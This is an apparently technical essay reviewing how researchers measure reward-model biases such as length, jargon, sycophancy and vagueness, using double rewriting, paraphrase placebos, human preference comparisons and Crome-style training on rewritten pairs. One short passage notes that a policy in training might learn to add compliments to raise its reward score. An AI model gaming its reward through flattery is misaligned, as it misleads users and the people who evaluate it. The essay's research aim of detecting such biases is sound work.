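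The assumption about direction also requires that V not depend on the starting text, so the second rewrite can't be more polished than the first. If extra polish in the second rewrite raises its reward by 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 too high for answers that started with the attribute and 0.1 too low for the others. These errors cancel in the ATE if the groups are equally large, but not in the ATT or ATU.

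Additivity can also fail. Suppose a reward model adds one point for extra detail in tidy text but only 0.4 in text full of typos, perhaps because typos make the facts harder to detect. Both rewrites are tidy, so double rewriting gives an effect of 1, even for messy originals that would gain only 0.4 from more detail. That estimate describes prose like the rewriter's rather than the answers in the dataset, though it is the more useful number if the policy already writes tidy answers.

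### A case that works: typos

Suppose the attribute is truly worth 1 point, typos cost 2, and every rewrite removes all typos. An answer with neither the attribute nor typos scores 5. Take an original that has both:

| Version | Attribute | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | 4 |
| First rewrite | no | no | 5 |
| Second rewrite | yes | no | 6 |

With one rewrite, the estimated effect is 4 − 5 = −1, which makes a useful attribute look harmful. Rewriting twice gives the correct estimate, 6 − 5 = 1.

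An original that has typos but lacks the attribute scores 3, its first rewrite 6 and its second 5. Rewriting once gives an effect of 6 − 3 = 3, while rewriting twice again gives 6 − 5 = 1. If half of the answers have the attribute and all of them have typos, the errors of single rewriting cancel in the ATE, since the average of −1 and 3 is 1. If only the answers with the attribute have typos, those answers still give −1 and the others give 1, so the average is 0 and the attribute seems to have no effect. Single rewriting is therefore most misleading when the attribute and the typos occur together in the original data, which is also when the naive comparison of averages fails.

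### A case that doesn't: a hundred extra words

Suppose the true effect is still 1, but the rewriter adds 100 words whenever it adds the attribute and cuts 100 words whenever it removes the attribute. The reward model gives 0.5 points for the extra words.

| Version | Attribute | Extra words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | none | 5 |
| First rewrite | yes | 100 | 6.5 |
| Second rewrite | no | none | 5 |

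Two rewrites give 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, and so does one. In general, let ḡ₁ be the average value of the accidental changes when the rewriter adds the attribute, and ḡ₀ their average value when it removes it. The double-rewrite estimate is then

true effect + ḡ₁ − ḡ₀

Rewriting twice cancels only the changes that the rewriter makes in both directions. If it opens every text with "Great question!", the effect of the compliment cancels out. If it adds the compliment only to detailed answers, the estimated effect of detail includes the effect of the compliment.

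Whether the 0.5 points are an error depends on the attribute. If the attribute is a friendly tone, the extra 100 words are padding, and the estimate of 1.5 is 50% too high. If the attribute is detail, the extra words may be needed to state the added facts. In that case, the total effect of detail is 1.5, and its effect at fixed length is 1. The scores are identical in both cases, so the researcher has to decide which changes belong to the attribute before running the analysis.

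Some evidence suggests that language models are better at adding an attribute than at removing it. He and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-5-mini, grade simple rewrites from 1 to 10. The average was 9.38 for adding a behaviour and 7.97 for removing one. A second judge found a smaller gap in the same direction. Every double-rewrite comparison pairs a rewrite that adds the attribute with one that removes it, so a difference in quality between them won't cancel out. When He and colleagues used a more careful procedure, which guides the rewriter with evidence, the first judge's averages were closer, at 9.60 for adding and 9.32 for removing. These grades are for overall quality, so we can't tell from them which off-target changes caused the difference.

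The two instructions can also differ in strength. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who later used double rewriting to measure five biases, asked for a more agreeable answer in the first step and for one without any agreeable language in the second. If the original had a little agreeable language, the second rewrite would remove that too.

### Reviews that start with a vowel

To test their method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose effect they knew. The attribute they chose was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make practically no difference to a reward model. They then added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. GPT-4o tends to correct typos without being asked, so this test repeats the first worked case, but with a true effect of zero.

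One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The reward model FsfairX scored it −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite started with "Great to see some of my favorite stars", and its second with "It was great to see". Both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero.

The same thing happened across the dataset. As Reber and colleagues increased the share of words with typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that rewriting twice removes the kind of error it is meant to remove. But the setting is about as favourable as possible, because the rewriter corrects spelling in both directions, and the only connection between a review's first letter and its typos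 is the one the experimenters created.

### Length in a sentiment classifier

In another test, the "reward model" was a classifier that estimates how positive a film review is. Its output should depend on sentiment and hardly at all on length. Reber and colleagues sampled about 9,000 reviews at a time, half positive and half negative. In the first sample, half of the reviews in each group were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative review was short.

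As expected, the naive estimate of length's effect rose steeply with this correlation. Single rewriting gave estimates near zero, but they became more negative as the correlation grew. The estimates from double rewriting stayed near zero throughout.

Here the target attribute is length, which is closer to what developers care about. But the outcome is a sentiment classifier's score, which makes the test easier to pass. When GPT-4o lengthens a review, it may add detail, hedges or technical words. These additions would affect the result only if they also changed the sentiment, whereas any of them could change a reward model's score. The known answer is also only an expectation, because nobody measured the classifier's true response to length.

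A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores of a real reward model, ArmoRM. This effect should be positive, though its size is unknown. The researchers took 5,148 answers from HelpSteer and varied how often helpful answers were also complex. Changing the mix of answers doesn't change the reward model, so the effect should stay the same. The naive estimate grew with the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and double rewriting was the steadier of the two.

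Reber and colleagues suggest using this kind of stability as a check, reasoning that errors which don't cancel would make the estimate sensitive to such correlations. That is true of errors that come from the original texts, such as typos, but not of the 100 extra words. The rewriter adds those to every answer that gains the attribute, whatever else is in the dataset, so the estimate would be 1.5, and wrong by the same amount, at every correlation.

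### Three reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to three open reward models, where nobody knows the true effects. The naive estimates were much larger than the corrected ones for every attribute except sentiment, where they were smaller. The single- and double-rewrite estimates also differed considerably.

The researchers conclude that the much-discussed length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. Their clearest example is a pair of models, one of which the company NCSOFT built to correct several suspected biases in the other, FsfairX, including a preference for length. The correction worked well by the naive measure, but the double-rewrite measure shows less length bias in FsfairX to begin with, and so a smaller improvement. It also suggests that the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

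The eight Reddit answers that Reber and colleagues print as random examples suggest where the difference comes from. With one rewrite, the longer version scores an average of 0.019 higher than the shorter one on ArmoRM's scale. With two rewrites, the average difference is 0.002. Many of the originals are short and untidy, so lengthening them also tidied them, and the tidying accounts for most of the apparent reward for length. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but the pattern fits this explanation.

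However, I would not conclude that length bias is an artefact. The results show that the methods give different estimates, and the typo experiment is a good reason to distrust the naive estimate and the single rewrite, but it is not direct evidence that the double-rewrite figure for length is right. Fein and colleagues did find length biases, in both directions, although they compared original solutions with rewritten ones and so may also have measured other changes the rewriter tends to make.

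### From typos to detail and helpfulness

When GPT-4o corrects a typo, the answer loses no content, and the second rewrite doesn't need to put the typo back. But shortening the bread answer might remove the reason for waiting. A model asked to add detail back can't recover that reason from the shortened answer, so it will supply another or leave it out. Either way, the rewrites have changed the content of the answer, which the proof puts in Z and assumes to be constant.

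This happens in the printed examples for helpfulness. One original, which human raters had marked as helpful, summarises a conversation about treatments for anxiety and scores 0.164. When told to make it less helpful, GPT-4o returned "There are pills and talking", which scores 0.047. When told to make that rewrite more helpful, it returned a request for more details about what the user needed to know about pills, which scores 0.040. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.117 points with one rewrite (the original minus the first rewrite) and −0.007 with two (the second rewrite minus the first).

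Double rewriting gives the worse answer here. The first rewrite destroyed the summary and the second didn't restore it, so the method compares two unhelpful texts. Comparing the original with the first rewrite at least contrasts a helpful text with an unhelpful one.

Seven of the eight random examples for helpfulness start from an answer labelled helpful. Across those seven, the helpful version scores 0.038 higher on average with one rewrite, and the average difference is almost exactly zero with two. In one of them, GPT-4o returned the text unchanged both times, so the estimated effect is necessarily zero. In another, the original answer is just "Horse racing", and the version meant to be less helpful explains what horse racing is. The corrected effects for helpfulness could therefore be small because it has little influence on the reward models' scores, or because GPT-4o often failed to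 restore it.

The examples for sentiment include a different fault, which double rewriting does not remove. One answer lists what a degree in criminal justice can offer. GPT-4o made it negative by changing "able to" to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making it positive again raised the score to 0.109. Both methods attribute a difference of about 0.07 to sentiment, but the negative version is also false, and a reward model should score it lower for that. As with the 100 words, the rewrites add and remove the off-target change along with the attribute.

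Sometimes the attribute doesn't apply to the text. For example, GPT-4o had to give a sentiment to a neutral question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by hand and kept only datasets in which the attribute was consistently well defined.

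### No ground truth for a good rewrite

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that "the quality of counterfactuals has no ground truth", so whether the rewriting worked is a subjective judgement. They add that in practice this judgement isn't very hard to make by looking at the rewrites, and they call for more formal validation.

A reader can spot an answer as bad as "There are pills and talking", and a word count can reveal the 100 extra words. Researchers should compare the counts for the two rewrites, not for the original and one rewrite, because changes common to both rewrites cancel out.

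Subtler differences are harder to find. A rewriter might choose slightly more confident verbs whenever it adds detail, and a reader could not detect this pattern from any single pair. If those verbs change the reward model's score, the estimated effect of detail still includes their effect.

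## Comparisons with harmless paraphrases and with human readers

People who read the rewrites can miss subtle off-target changes. Researchers can also use an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase, as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. They measure how much the paraphrase changes the score and check whether the targeted rewrite changes it more.

### Changing a patient's gender, or just the wording

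*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters on 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient whose gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence while leaving the gender alone changed it 14.1% of the time. A difference that large, about seven questions, would often arise by chance (p = 0.27), so the changes after a gender swap may not reflect gender bias.

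A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed its answer less often, after 7.4% of gender swaps and 6.0% of paraphrases. The difference between the two rates is small but probably real (p = 0.04).

The comparison is needed because any edit to a text changes the wording along with the target attribute. Without the paraphrases, a researcher can't tell how much of the 14.9% is due to gender and how much is due to the new wording.

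### Matching the amount of editing

A paraphrase is a fair placebo only if it changes about as much of the text as the targeted edit does. Yang and colleagues checked this by paraphrasing patient descriptions to different degrees and asking a Llama model whether the patient could manage at home. As the share of changed tokens (words or word fragments) rose from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14%.

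They therefore matched each paraphrase to its targeted edit by the share of the original's tokens that changed. They had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original and change the same share, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point. If every attempt missed, they used the closest one that didn't change too much. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

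Another, weaker placebo was a fixed sentence about a family member coming to the appointment, placed before the original. Several edits that made the patient sound uncertain or emotional had significantly larger effects than this sentence. Most of those differences disappeared when the edits were compared with matched paraphrases instead, so a placebo that is too mild can make an attribute look more important than it is.

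### Which effects remained

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a study which had concluded that changes to gender and style influence models' medical advice. Using 100 patient descriptions, they ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three questions about treatment, five measures of change and two Llama models. The edit had a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase in only 5 tests, all of which involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none of which involved gender.

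The model's own randomness would have been too weak a baseline for judging the edits. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers changed more after the edit than across repeated runs of the same prompt. In 12 of those 14, the change could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase.

With only 100 descriptions, the reanalysis could easily have missed small effects, but it would not have missed large ones. When Yang and colleagues asked the smaller model whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

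The method also detected a small bias in a larger sample. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each described a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, cutting the odds by roughly 40%. This shift rarely changed the answer, because the models usually gave one profession a much higher probability than the other. Gender swaps changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

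The same could happen with a reward model. If a compliment adds a little to every score, it may rarely change which of two answers scores higher, and a researcher who only counts wins could overlook the effect. A policy in training might still learn to add compliments, because training favors any increase in the score.

### Reward models react to paraphrases too

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so even a small gap between two versions of a text can look meaningful. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested how stable these scores are when only the wording changes. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and had Llama 3 paraphrase the prompt and both answers, after which a reward model should still score the better answer higher.

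| Reward model | Correct before paraphrasing | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 91% | 75% |
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 83% | 68% |
| GRM, Llama 3B | 90% | 76% |

For the first model in the table, at least 16% of the comparisons must have switched from right to wrong. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, since Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. But the drop is large enough that a score gap after a single rewrite is weak evidence about any particular attribute. The choice of placebo matters here too, since adding a random Twitter handle to the text lowered the same model's accuracy by only 2 points.

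### A paired test with eight answers

Suppose a language model rewrites each of eight plain answers twice, once to add detail and once as a paraphrase with the same amount of editing. A reward model then scores the original and both rewrites. The invented figures below show each rewrite's change in score from the original.

| Answer | Detailed version | Paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
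| 1 | +0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | +0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| 5 | +0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| 7 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| 8 | +0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Mean | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.5 |

Without the paraphrases, the researcher would report an effect of 0.6. But paraphrasing alone raises the score by 0.1 on average, perhaps because the language model tidies whatever it rewrites, which leaves 0.5. A paired t-test compares that mean with the spread of the eight differences:

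t = mean difference / (standard deviation / √n) = 0.5 / (0.71 / √8) = 2.0

With eight answers, a t-statistic of 2.0 or higher would occur about 4% of the time if detailed versions really gained no more than paraphrases.

Yang and colleagues mostly compare the size of the changes and ignore their direction, because a switch from one diagnosis to another isn't a move up or down. Ignoring direction can change the result, and direction is usually what matters for a reward model. In the table, the average size of a change is 0.6 for detailed versions and 0.5 for paraphrases, a difference that is not significant (t = 0.98). Paraphrases move the scores almost as far as detail does, but in both directions, while detail always raises them.

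Yang and colleagues also reanalysed DiscrimEval, a test of bias in decisions about people. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase. Those tests compared the sizes of the effects, so they don't rule out a consistent shift in one direction.

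When direction counts, the original answer drops out of the calculation, because

(R(detailed) − R(original)) − (R(paraphrase) − R(original)) = R(detailed) − R(paraphrase)

Here R is the reward model's score. As in double rewriting, both remaining texts come from a language model, so the stylistic quirks they share cancel. The paraphrase has an advantage over a second rewrite because it is made directly from the original and doesn't have to restore content that an earlier step removed. However, a model may tidy the text by different amounts when told to "paraphrase this" and when told to "add detail".

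A placebo would also help to interpret the tests in *RewardExplainer*, where adding a behaviour must raise the score and removing the behaviour must lower it. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of all proposals would pass both tests by chance. The trained explainer's pass rates of 38% to 48% are better than that, but less impressive than they first appear. He and colleagues made untargeted edits, which their judge models graded between 1.8 and 4.2 out of 10 as rewrites. The share of those edits that pass both reward tests would be more useful.

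### What a paraphrase can't control for

Comparing with harmless paraphrases subtracts the effect of changing words in general, but not the effect of a change that always accompanies the target attribute. Suppose the rewriter opens each detailed version with "Great question!" and the reward model adds 0.3 points for that. The paraphrases contain no compliment, so the remaining 0.5 consists of 0.3 for the compliment and 0.2 for detail, but the table looks the same as if all 0.5 came from detail. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their tests estimate the effect of the particular edits they made, not of the attribute behind them.

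Matching is also much harder for an attribute like detail than for gender. When the targeted edit changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a point of the target. The rest fell short by an average of 27 points. One patient asked a 38-word question about arm pain after sneezing. The colourful version required so much editing that GPT-5.2 wrote a "paraphrase" of more than 130 words, which added details such as that the pain was an ache and not a sharp stab. If a paraphrase has to be as long as a detailed rewrite, the writer must either pad it or invent details. Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase with invented details removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure.

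A placebo paraphrase needs checking for this reason. For *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1 reword 400 answers with as little overlap with the original wording as possible. They read 40 of the rewrites and judged that 39 kept the original meaning. The exception answered a question with only one correct reply, such as the name of a country, so any rewording would make it wrong. GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of the 400 as possibly invalid. These are good results, but checking meaning doesn't rule out changes in tone or formality, which may also affect a reward model's scores.

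When a paraphrase changes the meaning, it usually makes the test stricter, because the targeted edit's effect has to exceed the paraphrase's own effect. A non-significant result therefore shows only that the edit's effect can't be distinguished from that of these paraphrases, and the attribute may still have an effect.

### People as the reference

Paraphrases can help to show that a reward model responds to something in the targeted rewrites. They can't show whether it should. Perhaps people also prefer the detailed version. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, for five features that are common in text by language models:

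- length
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose
- jargon
- sycophancy
- vagueness, or many general claims in place of a few specific ones

They used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they mostly used researchers' questions about language technology. GPT-4o answered each question and then produced the two versions by double rewriting.

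Three people compared the two versions of each answer, chose one or called a tie, and gave a short written reason. The majority choice became the human preference. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the features. Vagueness required expert knowledge, so three of the study's authors judged those pairs, although they knew what the study was about.

Call the version with more of the feature the biased version. For pair i, let M = 1 if the model prefers it and H = 1 if the human majority does, and let both be 0 otherwise. Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures:

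skew = average of M over all pairs

miscalibration = average of |M − H| over all pairs

Skew is how often the model or people pick the biased version, and miscalibration is how often the model's choice differs from the human one. Suppose that in 10 pairs a reward model picks the longer answer 6 times and people pick it 3 times. The skew is 60% for the model and 30% for people. Miscalibration could range from 30%, if the model's 6 picks include all 3 of the people's, to 90%, if they include none.

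### How far people and reward models disagreed

Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average. The models picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people picked it in 33.7%. The models picked the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people picked it in 20.9%.

We should compare miscalibration with the disagreement that the overall rates would produce by chance. For structure, miscalibration was 12.6%, the lowest of the five. People and reward models each chose the list about 89.5% of the time, so they would have disagreed in only 19% of pairs even if their choices had been unrelated. For jargon, unrelated choices would have disagreed in 49% of pairs, and the actual figure was over 50%. The reward models therefore did no better than chance at identifying the pairs in which people preferred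 the jargon.

On sycophancy, the reward models picked the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people, who picked it about half the time. General-purpose language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

The human preferences were also uncertain. We can calculate how often all three people made the same choice, excluding ties and three-way splits, from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report.

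| Feature | Pairs with a majority | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 98 | 56 |
| Structure | 95 | 40 |
| Jargon | 91 | 29 |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 19 |
| Length | 89 | 14 |

For length, 75 of the 89 human preferences rest on a vote of two against one. All three readers agreed on the other 16%, whereas three people flipping coins would all agree on 25% of pairs. This comparison is only a rough guide, because readers could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Three different readers might have reversed many of these preferences, and each reversal would change whether the human preference agrees with the reward model.

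Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't compare their rewrites with paraphrases. Three of their four reward models are the ones in Wu and colleagues' table, and the accuracy of those models fell by 14 to 16 points after paraphrasing, so part of the 39.4% could be a reaction to wording in general. With about 90 pairs, the margin of error on a single model's skew is around 10 points, which makes a length skew of 60.1% barely distinguishable from an even split. The gap between the reward models and people is better evidence of a length bias than the skew alone.

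### A longer answer about exercise

In the printed example of a length rewrite, the sentence about exercise grows from 10 words to 41. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe length bias as a preference for longer answers even when the extra length adds no real information. But the longer version here adds information that someone who wants to start exercising could use, such as the 30 minutes a day and the resistance training.

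The longer version also contains jargon. "Strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification", and lower stress becomes lower cortisol, a hormone.

If a reward model scores the longer version higher, the cause could be the number of words, the mention of 30 minutes, the technical vocabulary or the hedge "may". A person who prefers the shorter version might object to the length or to "muscular fortification". People rejected the version with jargon in 79% of the jargon pairs, so if GPT-4o often added jargon when it made answers longer, some of the apparent human dislike of length is a dislike of jargon.

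Two more versions would help to separate these explanations. One would add words but no facts:

Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress.

The other would add facts but few words:

> Thirty minutes of jogging or cycling a day improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress.

A reward model that rewards length for its own sake should score the padded version above the original, while one that rewards useful facts should score the version with the 30 minutes higher. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) similarly tests the amount of information in an answer separately from its desirability, and includes a prompt for a verbose answer full of trivial information.

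The printed example for vagueness has the same problem. The specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is eight labelled points and a summary. People preferred the specific answer and the reward models preferred the vague one. Since these reward models chose the list in nearly nine out of ten structure pairs, they may have been responding to the labels rather than the vagueness.

Two printed examples can't show how common such changes are. In the published prompts, the instruction for removing list formatting is also identical to the one for removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the plain versions in the structure pairs may still have contained lists.

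### Penalising the biased versions

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with the training pairs described earlier, in which an unchanged chosen answer beats a rejected answer with the bias added. They used 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so the reward models didn't get noticeably worse overall.

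The average hides large differences between the features. All changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

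Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, because the original models didn't choose lists or agreeable answers more often than people did.

After training, the reward models picked the longer version much less often but agreed with people only slightly more. If every switch was from the longer version to the shorter one, the drops of 15.2 points in skew and 3.4 in miscalibration mean that the models corrected a wrong choice in 9.3% of pairs and switched away from a correct one in 5.9%. For vagueness, the same calculation gives 26.3% corrected and 3.6% spoiled. The models seem to have learned to mark down longer answers in general, including many that people preferred. We would expect this if some of the longer versions were better because of what they added.

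GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs, in many cases with the same instructions. If it tends to add jargon whenever it lengthens an answer, a reward model could improve on the length test by learning to penalize jargon. A test with a different rewriter, or with longer answers that people wrote, would show how much of the improvement carries over.

The same doubt applies to the human judgments. In the Skywork data, people chose jargon slightly more often than plain wording, but in the rewritten pairs they usually rejected it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when nothing else differs. The rewritten pairs may also contain a different kind of jargon. An expert answering a technical question uses technical terms because they are exact, whereas GPT-4o turned a plain sentence about blood pressure and body weight into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis"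 and "adipocyte lipolysis". A reward model that learns to avoid jargon like GPT-4o's may or may not treat the expert's terms correctly.

### Why agreement doesn't show isolation

Human judgements show whether people share a reward model's preference, but not whether the two versions differ in only one attribute, and neither result implies the other.

If people and a reward model both prefer the longer exercise answer because it mentions 30 minutes, miscalibration is zero even though the rewrite has not isolated length. Miscalibration can also be high when the isolation is perfect, for example if the rewrite adds only padding and the reward model prefers the padded version but people don't. A disagreement may also concern the wrong attribute. If people reject "muscular fortification" and the reward model doesn't, the disagreement would be recorded in the study as a length bias.

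More judgements of the same kind would measure the human preference more reliably but wouldn't explain it. Participants' written reasons could help, since someone who mentions the 30 minutes is evidently not reacting to length alone. But people don't always know or say what influenced them, and a short comment will rarely cover every difference between two answers.

### Rating each attribute separately

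A more direct check is to ask people to rate each version on several attributes without telling them which one the rewriter was supposed to change. CEBaB's crowdworkers did something similar when they judged each aspect of the edited restaurant reviews. For pairs meant to differ only in length, readers might rate new facts, jargon, hedging and friendliness from 0 to 4, while a program counts the words.

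Say that 90 length pairs give these average differences between the longer and the shorter version:

| Attribute | Average difference |
|---|---|
| New facts | +1.1 |
| Jargon | +0.7 |
| Hedging | +0.3 |
| Friendliness | 0.0 |

These invented ratings would show that the rewriter added facts and jargon as well as words, and that friendliness of tone isn't a concern. A preference judgement can't provide this information, whichever version is preferred.

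With the ratings, a researcher can also split the pairs by whether the longer version added facts. Suppose that a reward model picks the longer version in 54 of the 90 pairs (60%). It does so in 39 of the 60 pairs where the longer version added facts (65%) and in 15 of the 30 where it added none (50%). The preference for longer versions would then have little to do with length itself, though 30 pairs are too few to be sure because the margin of error is about 18 points. A study that plans to split its data needs several hundred pairs. If every longer version added facts, the researcher could not make this split and would need versions padded without new facts.

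A single grade for the whole rewrite is a poor substitute. The evidence-guided rewrites by He and colleagues received average grades above 9 out of 10, yet the printed examples contain off-target changes. In one, the rewriter was meant to add the source of the information to the answer "FM system". It returned "According to the statement, FM systems", which also corrected "system" to the plural that the question called for. The reward rose by 1.2 points, and it is impossible to tell from that pair how much of the gain came from the plural. In another, the rewriter was meant to add a question about which type of wave the user meant, but it did so by replacing an irrelevant question about the moon.

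Separate ratings take more work: 100 pairs need 300 judgements if each pair is judged three times, but 2,400 ratings if three people rate both versions on four attributes. Some attributes are also hard to rate consistently, as the HelpSteer2 raters found with verbosity. But a researcher can find out what a rewriter usually adds by rating a random sample rather than every pair. The sample would reveal a tendency as strong as the jargon in the invented table, and the researcher could then change the instruction before making the rest of the pairs.

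## Reward models trained on rewritten answers

If a rewriter adds jargon whenever it makes an answer longer, its rewrites can't be used to measure length bias accurately, but they may still be good training data. Crome, the training method by Srivastava and colleagues, depends on such imperfect rewrites being useful for training.

### How Crome makes its pairs

Crome starts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes of a good answer and what would raise or lower each one. It then rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute at a time, and the chosen answer to worsen one at a time. The reward model is trained to score each improved answer above its original and each worsened answer below it. If "detail" were on the list for the bread question, the model would be trained to score the detailed rewrite of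 the short bread answer above the short answer itself.

To cancel the side effects of rewriting, Crome reuses pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. In one example, two answers about the themes of a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about RS232 and RS485, two standards for serial connections. Neither answer helps with that question, so no difference between them should earn a higher score. The answers can come from the original data or from a rewrite, and making a tie pair requires no further editing.

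The loss has one term for each type of pair. Let Δ be the difference between the two scores (winner minus loser, where there is a winner), and let σ be the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula:

loss = − Σ log σ(Δ) − λ × Σ ½ ( log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) )

The first sum runs over the original and rewritten preference pairs, and the second over the ties. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1, so each tie counts as much as each preference. A tie pair contributes 0.693 to the loss when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points, so training pulls the two scores together. Their printed formula has an extra minus sign in the tie term, which would push the scores apart, so it is presumably a typo.

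### Gains over two baselines

The experiments cover models that score each answer separately, like the reward models discussed so far, and models that take both answers together and pick one. Srivastava and colleagues compare Crome with a plain model trained only on UltraFeedback and with RRM, an earlier method that pairs existing answers with the wrong questions but doesn't rewrite them. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

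| | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both answers and picks one | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Scores each answer separately | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

The 5.3-point gain in the abstract is Crome's gain over RRM in the top row. For the model that scores answers separately, the gain is 2.0 points, all from safety questions, where Crome was 10.9 points more accurate than RRM. Across the other three categories, Crome was about 1 point worse than RRM on average, and it was 3.3 points worse on the harder chat questions.

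RRM trains a reward model to prefer an answer to the question over an answer to a different question. It is a useful comparison because it doesn't try to isolate an attribute. In the bottom row, RRM gained 4.3 points over the plain model, while Crome gained 6.3. Rewriting made a much larger difference in the top row, where RRM gained only 1.3 points and Crome gained 6.6.

Crome was slightly less accurate than the plain model on new pairs from UltraFeedback (74.0% against 74.6% in both rows). We would expect a small loss like this if Crome had stopped using cues that predict the labels in that dataset but don't make answers better.

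Crome also did better on reWordBench, which changes the wording or presentation of inputs in ways that should not affect the correct choice. The average gain across 23 transformations was 9.1 points, but about three fifths of that came from three transformations that put a "jailbreak" text, meant to defeat safety training, before a harmful request. The gain on paraphrases was 5.6 points. On a test that appends the losing program to the winning one and vice versa, Crome's accuracy fell by 31 points.

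RewardBench 2 is a harder test, in which most questions have one good answer and three bad ones. Crome scored 63.6% overall, RRM 62.0% and the plain model 58.0%. Crome's largest gains over the plain model were on staying on topic (73.9%, against 58.6%) and safety (66.7%, against 54.9%). It did slightly worse than the plain model on mathematics (by four questions) and on following precise instructions (by three), but both differences are well within the noise.

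### Which parts of the method matter

When trained on rewritten pairs without ties, the model that reads both answers scored 3.5 points higher than RRM on RewardBench. Adding ties under unrelated questions raised the gain to 5.4 points, so roughly two thirds of the improvement over RRM came without them.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried two kinds of tie that do need rewriting:

- A paraphrase tie pairs an answer with a reworded version of itself.
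- An aligned tie pairs the chosen answer with a version of the rejected one, rewritten to match the chosen answer's content while keeping its own style.

These gave gains over RRM of 3.3 and 3.4 points, no better than using no ties. That doesn't fit the text's claim that every kind of tie helped, although aligned ties did best on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues think paraphrasing can accidentally change the content, and they found that the aligned rewrites didn't perfectly match the chosen answer's content. If so, both kinds of pair sometimes train the model to treat a real difference in quality as a tie.

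Another ablation replaced Gemini's attributes with five that usually have little to do with quality: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. This version was 4.6 points less accurate than Crome, which supports the choice of attributes. But Crome beat the plain model by 6.6 points, so the ablated version must still have beaten the plain model by about 2. Some of the benefit seems to come from training on more pairs of this type, whatever attribute they target.

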